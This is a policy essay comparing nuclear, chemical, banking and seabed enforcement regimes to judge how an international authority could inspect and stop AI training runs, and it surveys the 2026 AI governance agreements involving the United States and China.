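The Board has found six countries in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania and Libya largely disclosed their own violations. After its 1989 revolution, Romania asked for a special inspection to show that the old regime had secretly separated a little plutonium. Libya gave up a secret weapons programme in 2003 after talks with the United States and Britain, and let inspectors see it. South Africa, which had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled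 them before joining the NPT in 1991, went further and gave inspectors enough access and records to check that none were left.

All three governments wanted other countries to believe them. Inspection lets such a government prove its good faith, which it could hardly do by issuing statements, but it is less useful for changing an unwilling government's mind. The 179 states are also weak evidence about AI, because most of them had no weapons programme to hide. Under a limit on AI training, a few states with large AI industries would have most of the temptation to cheat.

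### An inspection that the host cannot refuse

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection requested by another member, whether the site is declared or not. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can block a request only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, or at least 31, must vote against the inspection within 12 hours. The accusing and accused states cannot vote.

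The IAEA needs a majority of its Board to press for a special inspection that the host state has refused, but an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead if as few as 11 Council members decline to block it. An accused state therefore needs many more supporters to avoid an OPCW challenge inspection than an IAEA special inspection.

Inspectors can usually stay for up to 84 hours. Under managed access, the accused state may remove sensitive papers and log off computers. These precautions are sensible at a chemical plant, where inspectors are looking for chemicals, but at a data centre they could hide the whole violation. A treaty on AI would therefore need narrower exceptions.

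No member has used the procedure since the convention took effect in April 1997. One possible explanation is deterrence, since governments that expect inspectors at five days' notice may decide not to cheat. The lack of requests cannot show whether this is true. But governments have made public accusations without using the procedure, so deterrence cannot be the whole explanation.

In March 2018, Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain had an obvious opportunity to demand an inspection in Russia, but it only asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to test samples in England. An accuser has to name a place to inspect, and Russia could have moved a small amount of nerve agent before inspectors arrived. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives a later example, in which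 the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation of Russia followed.

A state that demands an inspection also takes a political risk. If the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and helped to clear the state it suspects. It may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused state may demand an inspection in return. The convention also offers gentler methods, including formal questions that a member must answer within ten days, and governments try those first. The longer no state demands an inspection, the more hostile the first demand would look.

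Secrecy about the site would be a smaller problem for AI, because a government that suspected a large training run could probably name the data centre. Accusing another state would still carry political risk. A treaty could reduce that risk by letting the international body start an inspection itself when a meter stopped reporting or chips went missing. No government would then have to make an accusation, and the host state could treat the visit as routine.

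### Refusing a visit and leaving the treaty

Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran had all accepted legal duties towards inspectors. A stronger right of entry would have made each breach clearer and perhaps the referral quicker, but it would not have got inspectors past the guards. Guards at Fallujah stopped inspectors who were acting under a Security Council resolution.

Other governments can learn something from a refusal. North Korea's refusal to let inspectors into its waste stores made the laboratory results look much worse, and its neighbours began to plan for a nuclear-armed North Korea. But innocent states also refuse inspections to protect military secrets, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of a violation. An AI treaty could let a host state offer an alternative within a day, such as a visit by inspectors from a country it trusts. If the state rejected every alternative, an innocent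 explanation would become less plausible.

Withdrawing from the NPT is harder to punish, because the treaty allows it. A member must give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Iranian politicians have threatened to use this right. UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reports that lawmakers have registered ten proposals to leave, although Iran was still a member in December 2026. The threat makes other governments cautious, since they might lose even the limited access they have.

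Safeguards under the 1971 model agreement normally end when a state leaves the NPT. Some older IAEA agreements cover particular items that one country supplied to another, and those safeguards do not depend on NPT membership. An AI treaty could copy this by attaching monitoring duties to chips when members sell them. A state that left would still have to allow inspections of the chips it had bought as a member. It could ignore that duty, but other members would have a clear legal reason to cut off repairs and new supplies.

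### Protection by a veto

A referral to the Security Council is less of a threat to a state that has the support of a permanent member. The Council acted against Iraq in 1991, Iran from 2006 and North Korea after its test because no permanent member blocked it. It took no action over Dair Alzour. After the Iranian referral in September 2026, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the attempt to increase pressure through the Council "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

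The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal designed it so that Iran's friends could not veto the return of sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* explains that if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single country could bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the old sanctions returned on 27 September.

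Russia and China say that the process was invalid and the sanctions have expired. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The committee in charge of the sanctions had no chair and could not work. So snapback kept a veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but enforcing them still required cooperation from countries that opposed them. A Russian veto in March 2024 had similarly ended 14 years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea.

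The UN General Assembly can criticise a Security Council veto, but it cannot overturn one or impose binding sanctions in the Council's place. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the Assembly met on 1 October to discuss the veto on Iran.

The case of Syria's chemical weapons shows that a treaty body can sometimes act without the Security Council. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of force, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria should join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its stocks. Inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but Syrian forces later used chemical weapons again. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation into who was responsible. The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the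 organisation identify attackers itself. Wasil notes that they later suspended some of Syria's membership rights, while Russia's support protected Syria from harsher measures in the Council.

Members of an AI treaty could let its governing body find a member in breach and suspend its benefits by majority vote. They would need the Security Council only for measures that also bind non-members, such as worldwide sanctions or the use of force.

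### When the suspect is a permanent member

If the Security Council suspected the United States or China of exceeding a limit on training, it could not impose sanctions without that country's agreement. The rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from voting applies only to peaceful settlement, not to enforcement.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, but a member state can complain to the UN Security Council and ask for an investigation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States rightly suspected a secret weapons programme but never lodged a complaint, and Moscow could have vetoed any investigation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military origin of the outbreak in 1992. The first formal complaint came in 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running biological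 weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten Council members abstained.

Great powers have occasionally corrected a violation without the Council. In 1983 an American satellite found a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union insisted it was for tracking satellites. In 1987 it let members of the US Congress visit the site, and in 1989 it admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down. It wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, which the United States would not sign until the radar was gone. The United States was less successful in 2014, when it accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and five years later the United States left the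 treaty that banned such missiles.

In both disputes the main penalty available was that the other side could withhold cooperation or stop observing the limit. The same would be true of an AI treaty between the United States and China. Suppose that cheating is worth g a month to a state until its rival responds after m months, and that the renewed race then costs the cheater ℓ a month for n months. The state has a reason to cheat if

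gm > ℓn

If g is three times ℓ and the race would last two years, cheating is worthwhile only if the rival takes more than eight months to respond. The rival can treat a refused inspection as a reason to resume its own training within weeks, without waiting for proof or a UN vote. This makes m small and cheating unattractive.

But this response brings back the race that the treaty was supposed to prevent, and a rival might resume training over a misunderstanding. It also works only if neither side can win in the first few months. If a government expects one secret training run to give it a lasting lead over every other country, the threat of a later race will not deter it.

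## How well direct powers over firms have worked

Direct authority may work better on an AI developer than inspection has worked on unwilling governments, because a company normally can't post soldiers to keep inspectors out, as the Iraqi government did near Fallujah. Europe has used direct authority since the 1950s, first over coal and steel producers and later over nuclear plants, banks and AI developers.

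The nuclear case is the closest analogy to a limit on AI training. Euratom inspectors have direct authority over nuclear companies, and they often work in the same plants as inspectors from the IAEA, whose authority depends on agreements with states.

### Euratom's right of entry

Six countries signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, in 1957. Every EU member now belongs to it, and the European Commission runs its inspections. The motive was partly commercial. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a Commission lawyer, explains in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the United States was then the largest supplier of nuclear material and wanted its exports to stay traceable and in civilian use.

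Under Chapter 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), anyone who runs a nuclear plant must describe it directly to the Commission and keep records of the material in it. Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The Commission consults the host state before an inspector's first visit, but not before that inspector's later visits. The state can send officials along, but they must not delay the inspection.

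If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. The host state's authorities must then make sure the inspectors get in. A three-day delay would matter little in a 116-day training run, but in the 28-hour run only the emergency order would be useful, and only if the police acted quickly.

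Euratom cannot fine anyone for breaking these rules. Its four sanctions, from mildest to harshest, are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under outside administrators, and the removal of nuclear material.

Euratom's compulsory inspections cover civilian plants in France, a nuclear-weapon state, whereas the IAEA's do not. They exclude material that a state is processing for defence or keeping in a military establishment. In 2005, in a case about a British naval training reactor, the Court of Justice ruled more broadly that the Euratom treaty does not apply to military uses.

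Euratom and the IAEA took a long time to work out how to inspect the same sites together. At first, IAEA inspectors either watched Euratom's or joined them in mixed teams, and the two bodies duplicated much of their work. In 1992 they adopted the principle of "one job, one person", under which they share tasks and equipment but draw their own conclusions. Euratom also collects the operators' accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports. An AI treaty could divide the work similarly, with a regional or national body collecting records from developers and a global body checking them.

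Euratom's right to enter every known plant did not give it a way to find secret ones. Its inspectors mainly compare declared material with the accounts. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, they do not routinely use the methods that reveal undeclared work, such as environmental sampling. The IAEA gained wider powers to look for such work in the EU only when the Additional Protocol took effect there in 2004.

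Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, credits Euratom's powers for the lack of any detected major diversion since 1958. Kilb worked for Euratom, and a lack of detected cases is weak evidence anyway. European power companies also had little to gain from diverting uranium. An AI developer that wants a larger model than its rivals has much more reason to cheat.

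### A pallet sent to Seattle

Euratom imposed its harshest sanction so far on Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company with about 200 staff in Lingen, Germany, after it shipped uranium oxide abroad by mistake. In May 1990 an employee left a pallet of the uranium oxide beside some empty containers in a loading yard. Another employee saw the radioactivity labels, assumed that the containers on the pallet were empty too, and relabelled them. A lorry took them to Luxembourg, and a cargo plane flew them to Seattle.

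The German company's American parent found the uranium on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The German company had not noticed that the uranium was missing. It told the Commission the next day.

The three boxes weighed about 147 kg and held roughly 4.6 kg of uranium-235, a sixteenth of the IAEA's 75 kg "significant quantity" for low-enriched uranium. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) accepted that nobody had meant to divert anything, but called the breach too serious for a warning and put the company under administration for four months. The administrators could see every document and give managers or staff any instruction, but only on safeguards matters.

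Germany had to agree on the choice of administrators, and did so in a letter of 15 August (European Commission, 1990). The administrators started work on 21 August, 98 days after the discovery in America.

The company appealed in October, and under the treaty an appeal automatically suspends the sanction. The Commission asked for immediate enforcement, and the Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted it on 7 December, two weeks before the four months were due to end. By then the company had said it did not oppose the administrators staying. The Court rejected its challenge to the sanction in 1993.

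An international body had sent people into a private company and given them the power to overrule its managers, which is close to what an order to stop a training run would require. But the company had reported itself, and Germany cooperated. Even with these advantages, the 98 days would have used up 84 per cent of the 116-day run. It would be even worse if an appeal automatically suspended the stop order.

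### Sellafield's accounts

A later case involved far more dangerous material but led to a milder sanction. In April 2005, staff at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, found that about 83 cubic metres of acid had leaked into a sealed cell over several months. The acid contained around 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. None of it left the building, but nobody had detected the leak in time from the nuclear material accounts.

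The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 15 February 2006* warned Sellafield's operator about its accounting and reporting across the site, including at THORP. It did not find that any material had been lost or diverted. The Irish Times' *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'* reported that the company had four months to fix the problems and six more to prove the changes worked.

The company appealed on 27 April, which suspended the warning. The deadlines were to run from the publication of the Commission's decision, which came only in September, so they never ran while the warning was in force. The two sides agreed to pause the court case and negotiate. According to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), they drew up a programme of improvements, met regularly to review it, and had the results checked on site. The Commission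 withdrew the warning in August 2009, three and a half years after issuing it.

Sellafield improved its accounts, which was the purpose of the warning. But a regulator has years to insist on better procedures when a tank is leaking, and does not have that long during an AI training run.

The British government owned the operator, and the Commission had already tried to put pressure on the government. In 2004 it ordered Britain to bring waste storage at Sellafield into line with Euratom's rules. The Irish Times' *EU warns UK to clean up Sellafield or face fines* reported complaints about the accounts and inspectors' access. Mahony's *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* quotes the energy commissioner as saying that Britain had made "all sorts of commitments" since 2000 and kept none. So the Commission had direct authority over the operator but still had to argue with the state that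 paid for the work.

From 1990 to 2006 the Commission imposed sanctions in eight cases, putting one operator under administration and issuing seven warnings. The Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin lists none since. With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether operators obeyed because they feared the sanctions or because they had little wish to disobey.

Updating the rules also takes time. The European Commission (2025) reports that a 2022 evaluation found technical change had gradually made the 2005 reporting regulation less effective. The Commission proposed a replacement in December 2023, the member states approved it, and it took effect in July 2025. If the compute needed for a given AI result halves every eight months, it would have fallen by about four-fifths over those 19 months.

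### Supervising the largest banks

Bank supervision is closer to the daily work of an AI authority, because bankers have a strong financial reason to take risks that others may have to pay for. The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the largest euro-area banks in November 2014, after national supervisors had let several of their own banks get into serious trouble. It directly supervises about 110 banking groups, which hold more than four-fifths of the area's banking assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks, though the ECB can take over any of them.

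A joint team of ECB and national supervisors oversees each large bank. The team's head usually comes from a different country than the bank, as a precaution against favouring a national champion. The ECB also carries out more than a hundred on-site inspections a year, and national authorities supply most of the inspectors.

If a bank resists an inspection, the ECB relies on national officials to enforce it, and some countries require a warrant. The national judge may check that the ECB's decision is authentic and that the force requested is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the inspection is lawful. An AI treaty could divide the work between courts in the same way.

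The ECB can fine a bank up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, or twice the profit from the breach. If a bank ignores a decision, the ECB can also charge it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Actual penalties have been much smaller. In 2025 the ECB charged the Spanish bank Abanca about €188,000 for being late with an assessment of climate risks. The courts review the ECB's decisions, and in 2020 they partly annulled fines on the French group Crédit Agricole because the ECB had not explained how it set the amounts.

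Most of the European Central Bank's influence over banks comes from its power to decide each year how much extra capital each bank must hold. For a bank with €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, an increase of half a percentage point requires another €2 billion in capital. An AI authority could similarly limit the size of each developer's training runs according to its record, so that a developer with poor records or weak security would have to train smaller models. The limit would affect the developer immediately, without a trial.

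Only the European Central Bank (ECB) can withdraw a bank's licence, whether the bank is small or large, and it does so as a last resort. The case of ABLV, a Latvian bank it supervised directly, shows how much the ECB depends on other authorities. National authorities were still responsible for anti-money-laundering supervision. On 13 February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV of large-scale money laundering and proposed cutting it off from the American financial system. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and within ten days the ECB had declared the bank failing or likely to fail. The ECB withdrew its licence in July.

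The threat of losing access to dollars brought down ABLV, a bank that the ECB had supervised for more than three years. A Luxembourg court refused to wind up ABLV's subsidiary there, although the ECB had declared both banks failing. The EU has since created an authority that will directly supervise about 40 financial companies' safeguards against money laundering from 2028.

The ECB has even less control outside the countries it supervises. In 2024 it told Austria's Raiffeisen Bank International to shrink its Russian business faster. The bank could cut its lending there, but a Russian court, in a separate lawsuit, barred it from transferring the shares in its Russian subsidiary. A developer with its head office in a treaty state and its data centre in a state outside the treaty could similarly face conflicting orders from the international body and the local courts.

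### Brussels and a training run in Texas

The European Commission also has direct powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. But the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

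The Commission can demand documents and information. If doubts remain, or if independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access to the model through its ordinary interface, or for access to its source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Giving false answers and refusing access are also offences.

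These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026 the Commission had held its powers for four months, too short a time to judge them. The Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, gives an idea of how long enforcement might take. The Commission opened its first investigations under that law in March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta in April 2025, 13 months later, which is more than three times the length of the 116-day training run.

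Suppose an American developer plans a training run in Texas that will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and intends to sell the model in Europe. Commission guidelines of July 2025 expect developers to estimate the compute before a large run starts, so the Commission might learn of the run before training begins. It could ask questions, fine the developer for lying, and later keep the model out of the EU. It could collect the fine from the developer's European subsidiaries and from European customers' payments, since national courts in the EU enforce such decisions.

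However, the AI Act gives the Commission no right to enter the data centre. Duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Act does not make larger training runs illegal. The Commission might argue that the duty to reduce risk requires a pause, but it could not force anyone in Texas to switch off a machine. American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments.

The Act hardly applies to a developer that never intends to offer its model in Europe. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and models used only for military or national security purposes. A developer that kept a powerful model in its own laboratory could argue that the Act did not cover the model, although the Act's preamble treats some internal uses that affect people in the EU as placing a model on the market.

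The host state may also retaliate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under a separate law on online content. Later that month the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed that law, from entering the United States. Breton no longer had any part in enforcing it, but the ban could lead serving officials to fear similar treatment.

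### A fine and a stop order compared

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if

pF > G

where p is the chance that the authority detects and proves the violation, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains from it. With $50 billion of turnover, a 3 per cent fine is $1.5 billion. If the chance of paying it is one in two, the expected cost is $750 million.

An expected fine of $750 million is enough to stop a company from exceeding a training limit to gain $500 million. If the company stands to gain $5 billion, even certain detection would not deter it, because the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. With a one-in-two chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion, or 20 per cent of turnover. Delay weakens the deterrent further. If the company expects to pay in three years and discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year, the $750 million is worth about $560 million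 today. And since the AI Act bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, a company that has doubled its revenue since then pays at most 1.5 per cent of its current revenue.

An order that stops the run takes away the model instead of charging for it. Suppose the finished model is worth $5 billion and the run costs $1 billion. With only the fine to fear, the company expects to make

5 − 1 − 0.75 = $3.25 billion.

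If the authority has a one-in-two chance of stopping the run just before it finishes, and imposes no fine, the company expects

(0.5 × 5) − 1 = $1.5 billion.

The company would still go ahead. The stop order alone would deter it only if the order had a better than 80 per cent chance of success. If the company also had to pay the fine whenever the authority stopped the run, the order would need about a 62 per cent chance.

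The stop order is much better than a fine even when neither deters the company, because in half of cases it still prevents the model from being built, which a fine never does. If the limit is meant to prevent a dangerous model, that difference matters more than the money. Fines suit late reports and missing records, where the company gains little and there is time to collect the fine.

When an authority stops a training run early, the developer loses less of its investment, so it has less to fear from trying again. An early stop order must therefore also carry a penalty, such as a one-year ban on training large models.

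### Mining companies with a choice of regulators

The International Seabed Authority supervises companies more widely than any European body, but it has one very large gap. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it to manage minerals on the ocean floor outside national waters. It has about 170 members and is based in Jamaica. Companies sign contracts with it directly, and it can inspect their work, fine them, or suspend or end their contracts after serious violations.

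A company also needs a member state as its sponsor, and the sponsor must use its own law to make the company comply. The Authority generally cannot carry out a penalty until the company has had a reasonable chance to challenge it before an international tribunal. The design thus mixes direct authority with host-state consent. So far the Authority has issued about 30 contracts, all for exploration, and it was still negotiating its rules for commercial mining when an American alternative opened.

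The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law allows it to license American companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to issue such permits faster. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian business, applied to mine in the Pacific. Two of the company's other subsidiaries already held exploration contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

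The Authority objected that it alone could permit mining there. In July 2025 its Council asked the legal and technical commission to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations. In January 2026 the US regulator merged its exploration and mining procedures, and the company filed a combined application for about 65,000 square kilometres.

The Metals Company bypassed the Authority by using a subsidiary in a powerful state that had never consented to the regime. It did not need to move its headquarters or fight the Authority's inspectors. An AI developer could do the same by having a subsidiary carry out its largest training run in a country outside the treaty, if that country had enough chips and electricity.

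Members of the Authority have some influence over a company that seeks permission to mine from the United States instead. The Metals Company, for example, relies on a mining ship owned by Allseas, which is based in Switzerland, a member state. The convention forbids members to recognise mining rights acquired outside the Authority's system, but each member decides whether to act on this. Such pressure on suppliers and buyers resembles the trade restrictions in plans to certify states, and adds little to the Authority's direct powers.

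### Courts, membership and national police

Direct powers have worked best where companies and governments accept the authority of the same court, where membership is worth keeping, and where national officials will carry out decisions.

| Body | Shared court | What a state would lose by leaving | Who uses force if a company resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | EU Court of Justice | Common nuclear supply and trade agreements | National authorities |
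| ECB supervision | EU Court of Justice | The euro, for states that use it | National authorities |
| Commission, under the AI Act | EU Court of Justice | The EU's single market | National authorities in the EU, nobody elsewhere |
| Seabed Authority | An international tribunal | Internationally recognised mining rights | Sponsoring states |

National enforcement is common to all of them. No body in the table has police, and none has needed them often.

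The European bodies' powers also depend on more than the treaty clauses that grant them. Their members trade freely with each other, share a parliament and many other laws, and have for decades accepted losing cases in the same court. A new AI treaty could copy the wording of Euratom's right of entry, but its members would not have the same reasons to honour it. The Seabed Authority also has a tribunal, but the United States doesn't accept the Authority's jurisdiction over seabed mining.

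EU countries that do not use the euro can choose to place their banks under the ECB's supervision and can later end the arrangement. Bulgaria and Croatia joined this way in 2020, before they adopted the euro. An AI body could offer similar terms to states that wanted to try direct authority before committing to it, though a state could then leave just as its developer approached the limit.

### Britain leaves Euratom

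Britain accepted Euratom's direct nuclear inspections for 47 years. It left because of Brexit, not because of Euratom's sanctions, although four of the eight were against British operators. After the 2016 referendum on leaving the EU, ministers wanted to end the Court of Justice's authority in Britain, and they treated Euratom membership as legally tied to EU membership. The government gave notice of both departures in March 2017. The Council of the European Union records that Britain withdrew from Euratom on 31 January 2020, and Euratom's rules stopped applying there at the end of that year.

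The national regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, took over the work. Its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes how it now regulates British operators and helps the IAEA carry out its own inspections. Sellafield, which stores most of Britain's roughly 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, moved from a supervisor that could enter without fresh consent to one that answers to the British government. The IAEA can still inspect civilian plants, but as a nuclear-weapon state Britain offers that access voluntarily.

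Leaving Euratom took Britain almost four years. It had to negotiate a new agreement with the IAEA and make new arrangements with suppliers such as the United States, Canada and Australia, which would not trade nuclear goods without safeguards. A country that wanted to keep importing AI chips might likewise leave a treaty slowly and arrange a replacement. If it already had all the chips it needed for a training run the treaty forbade, it would have much less reason to wait.

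## Whether the United States and China would accept either design

The United States and China share no court like Euratom's, and neither has accepted outside authority over a training run. Other governments have gone further in a joint statement, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 and the Dutch government published the next day. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders ask developers to accept mandatory tests and independent evaluation before they release a model. They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

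The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Of the five states that Belfield thinks could control the supply of advanced chips, only the Netherlands signed.

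A country that has not signed the declaration does not necessarily oppose it. France led a similar declaration seven weeks later, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when his country chairs the G20 in 2027.

The statement does not specify which kind of authority the new institution would have. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA. That comparison suggests host-state consent, but "enable verification" could mean anything from a panel that reads national reports to inspectors with their own right of entry. The tests would also come after training. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not openly ask for a slowdown.

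### What the 2026 agreements require

| Agreement | Who accepted it | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 16 July | 38 founding members, including China | Member states | A treaty for states that approve it |
| Call for Control, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Developers, governments and UN members | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | The United States and China | The two governments | A political promise |
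| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and six companies | The companies | None |
| Paris call, 9 November | Six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups | Governments and developers | None |

None of the five limits the size of a training run. Only China's organisation is backed by a treaty, and it is unlikely to take on an inspectorate, given its stated aim of avoiding "unnecessary" restrictions.

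The White House accord comes closest to supervising training in the United States. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page document with four layers: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The companies are to monitor their models during training and after release, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe how to test. The signatories say their measures could later become law.

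Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committee meet by then. The auditor will report any problems to that committee, and no public official has a duty to act on them.

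The Paris call also leaves authority with national governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the matters that need immediate results, while the Canadian version omits the word. The omission may be only a drafting slip, but an inspectorate would need verification.

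Global News counts Japan among the first endorsers, but Canada's list does not include it. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement set no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who studies technology law at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such a declaration will not work without regulators to follow it up.

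### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his UN speech on 22 September, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. Within days, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. So Trump's objection to international authority does not extend to dealing with China directly.

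The channel is at an early stage. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He says they would probably also need technical staff to run the channel. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

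*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the two countries to meet by November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and did not mention inspections or limits on training. An earlier AI dialogue under President Biden met only once, in Geneva in May 2024.

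### Evaluators under contract and inspectors with legal powers

Some developers have called for more supervision than their governments have. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, writes that the governments' September statement echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global AI body.

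Amodei and Altman also briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Aguirre, they and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. Aguirre does not mention any request for a power to halt a training run.

An evaluator embedded in a laboratory may learn more than an inspector who visits twice a year, but the evaluator's access depends on a contract that the developer helps write. If the contract allows either side to end it with 30 days' notice, a developer that gives notice on the first day of the 116-day run will have no evaluators for the last 86 days. A developer that breaks the contract may owe damages, but a court is unlikely to order it to stop training. Confidentiality clauses may also keep the evaluators from warning foreign governments, and rival developers that sign no contract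 have no obligations to the evaluators.

Under public authority, a developer must admit inspectors even if it has not agreed to, and refusing is an offence. A law can combine the two arrangements. Publicly traded American companies choose and pay their own auditors, but the law requires the audit, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the audit firms. Congress could create a similar system around the accord's external auditor. Developers that welcome evaluators today may still oppose such a law, although the accord's signatories have accepted that one might follow.

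### Obstacles in American law

A president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. The president could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 with an interim limit on strategic missiles. A president can make an agreement alone more quickly, but the next president can drop it, and it would give little legal basis for imposing new duties on developers.

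Congress would also have to write the treaty's rules into American law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and international inspectors first visited private American chemical plants in 2000. At that pace, an AI treaty would reach developers about three years after the Senate approved it.

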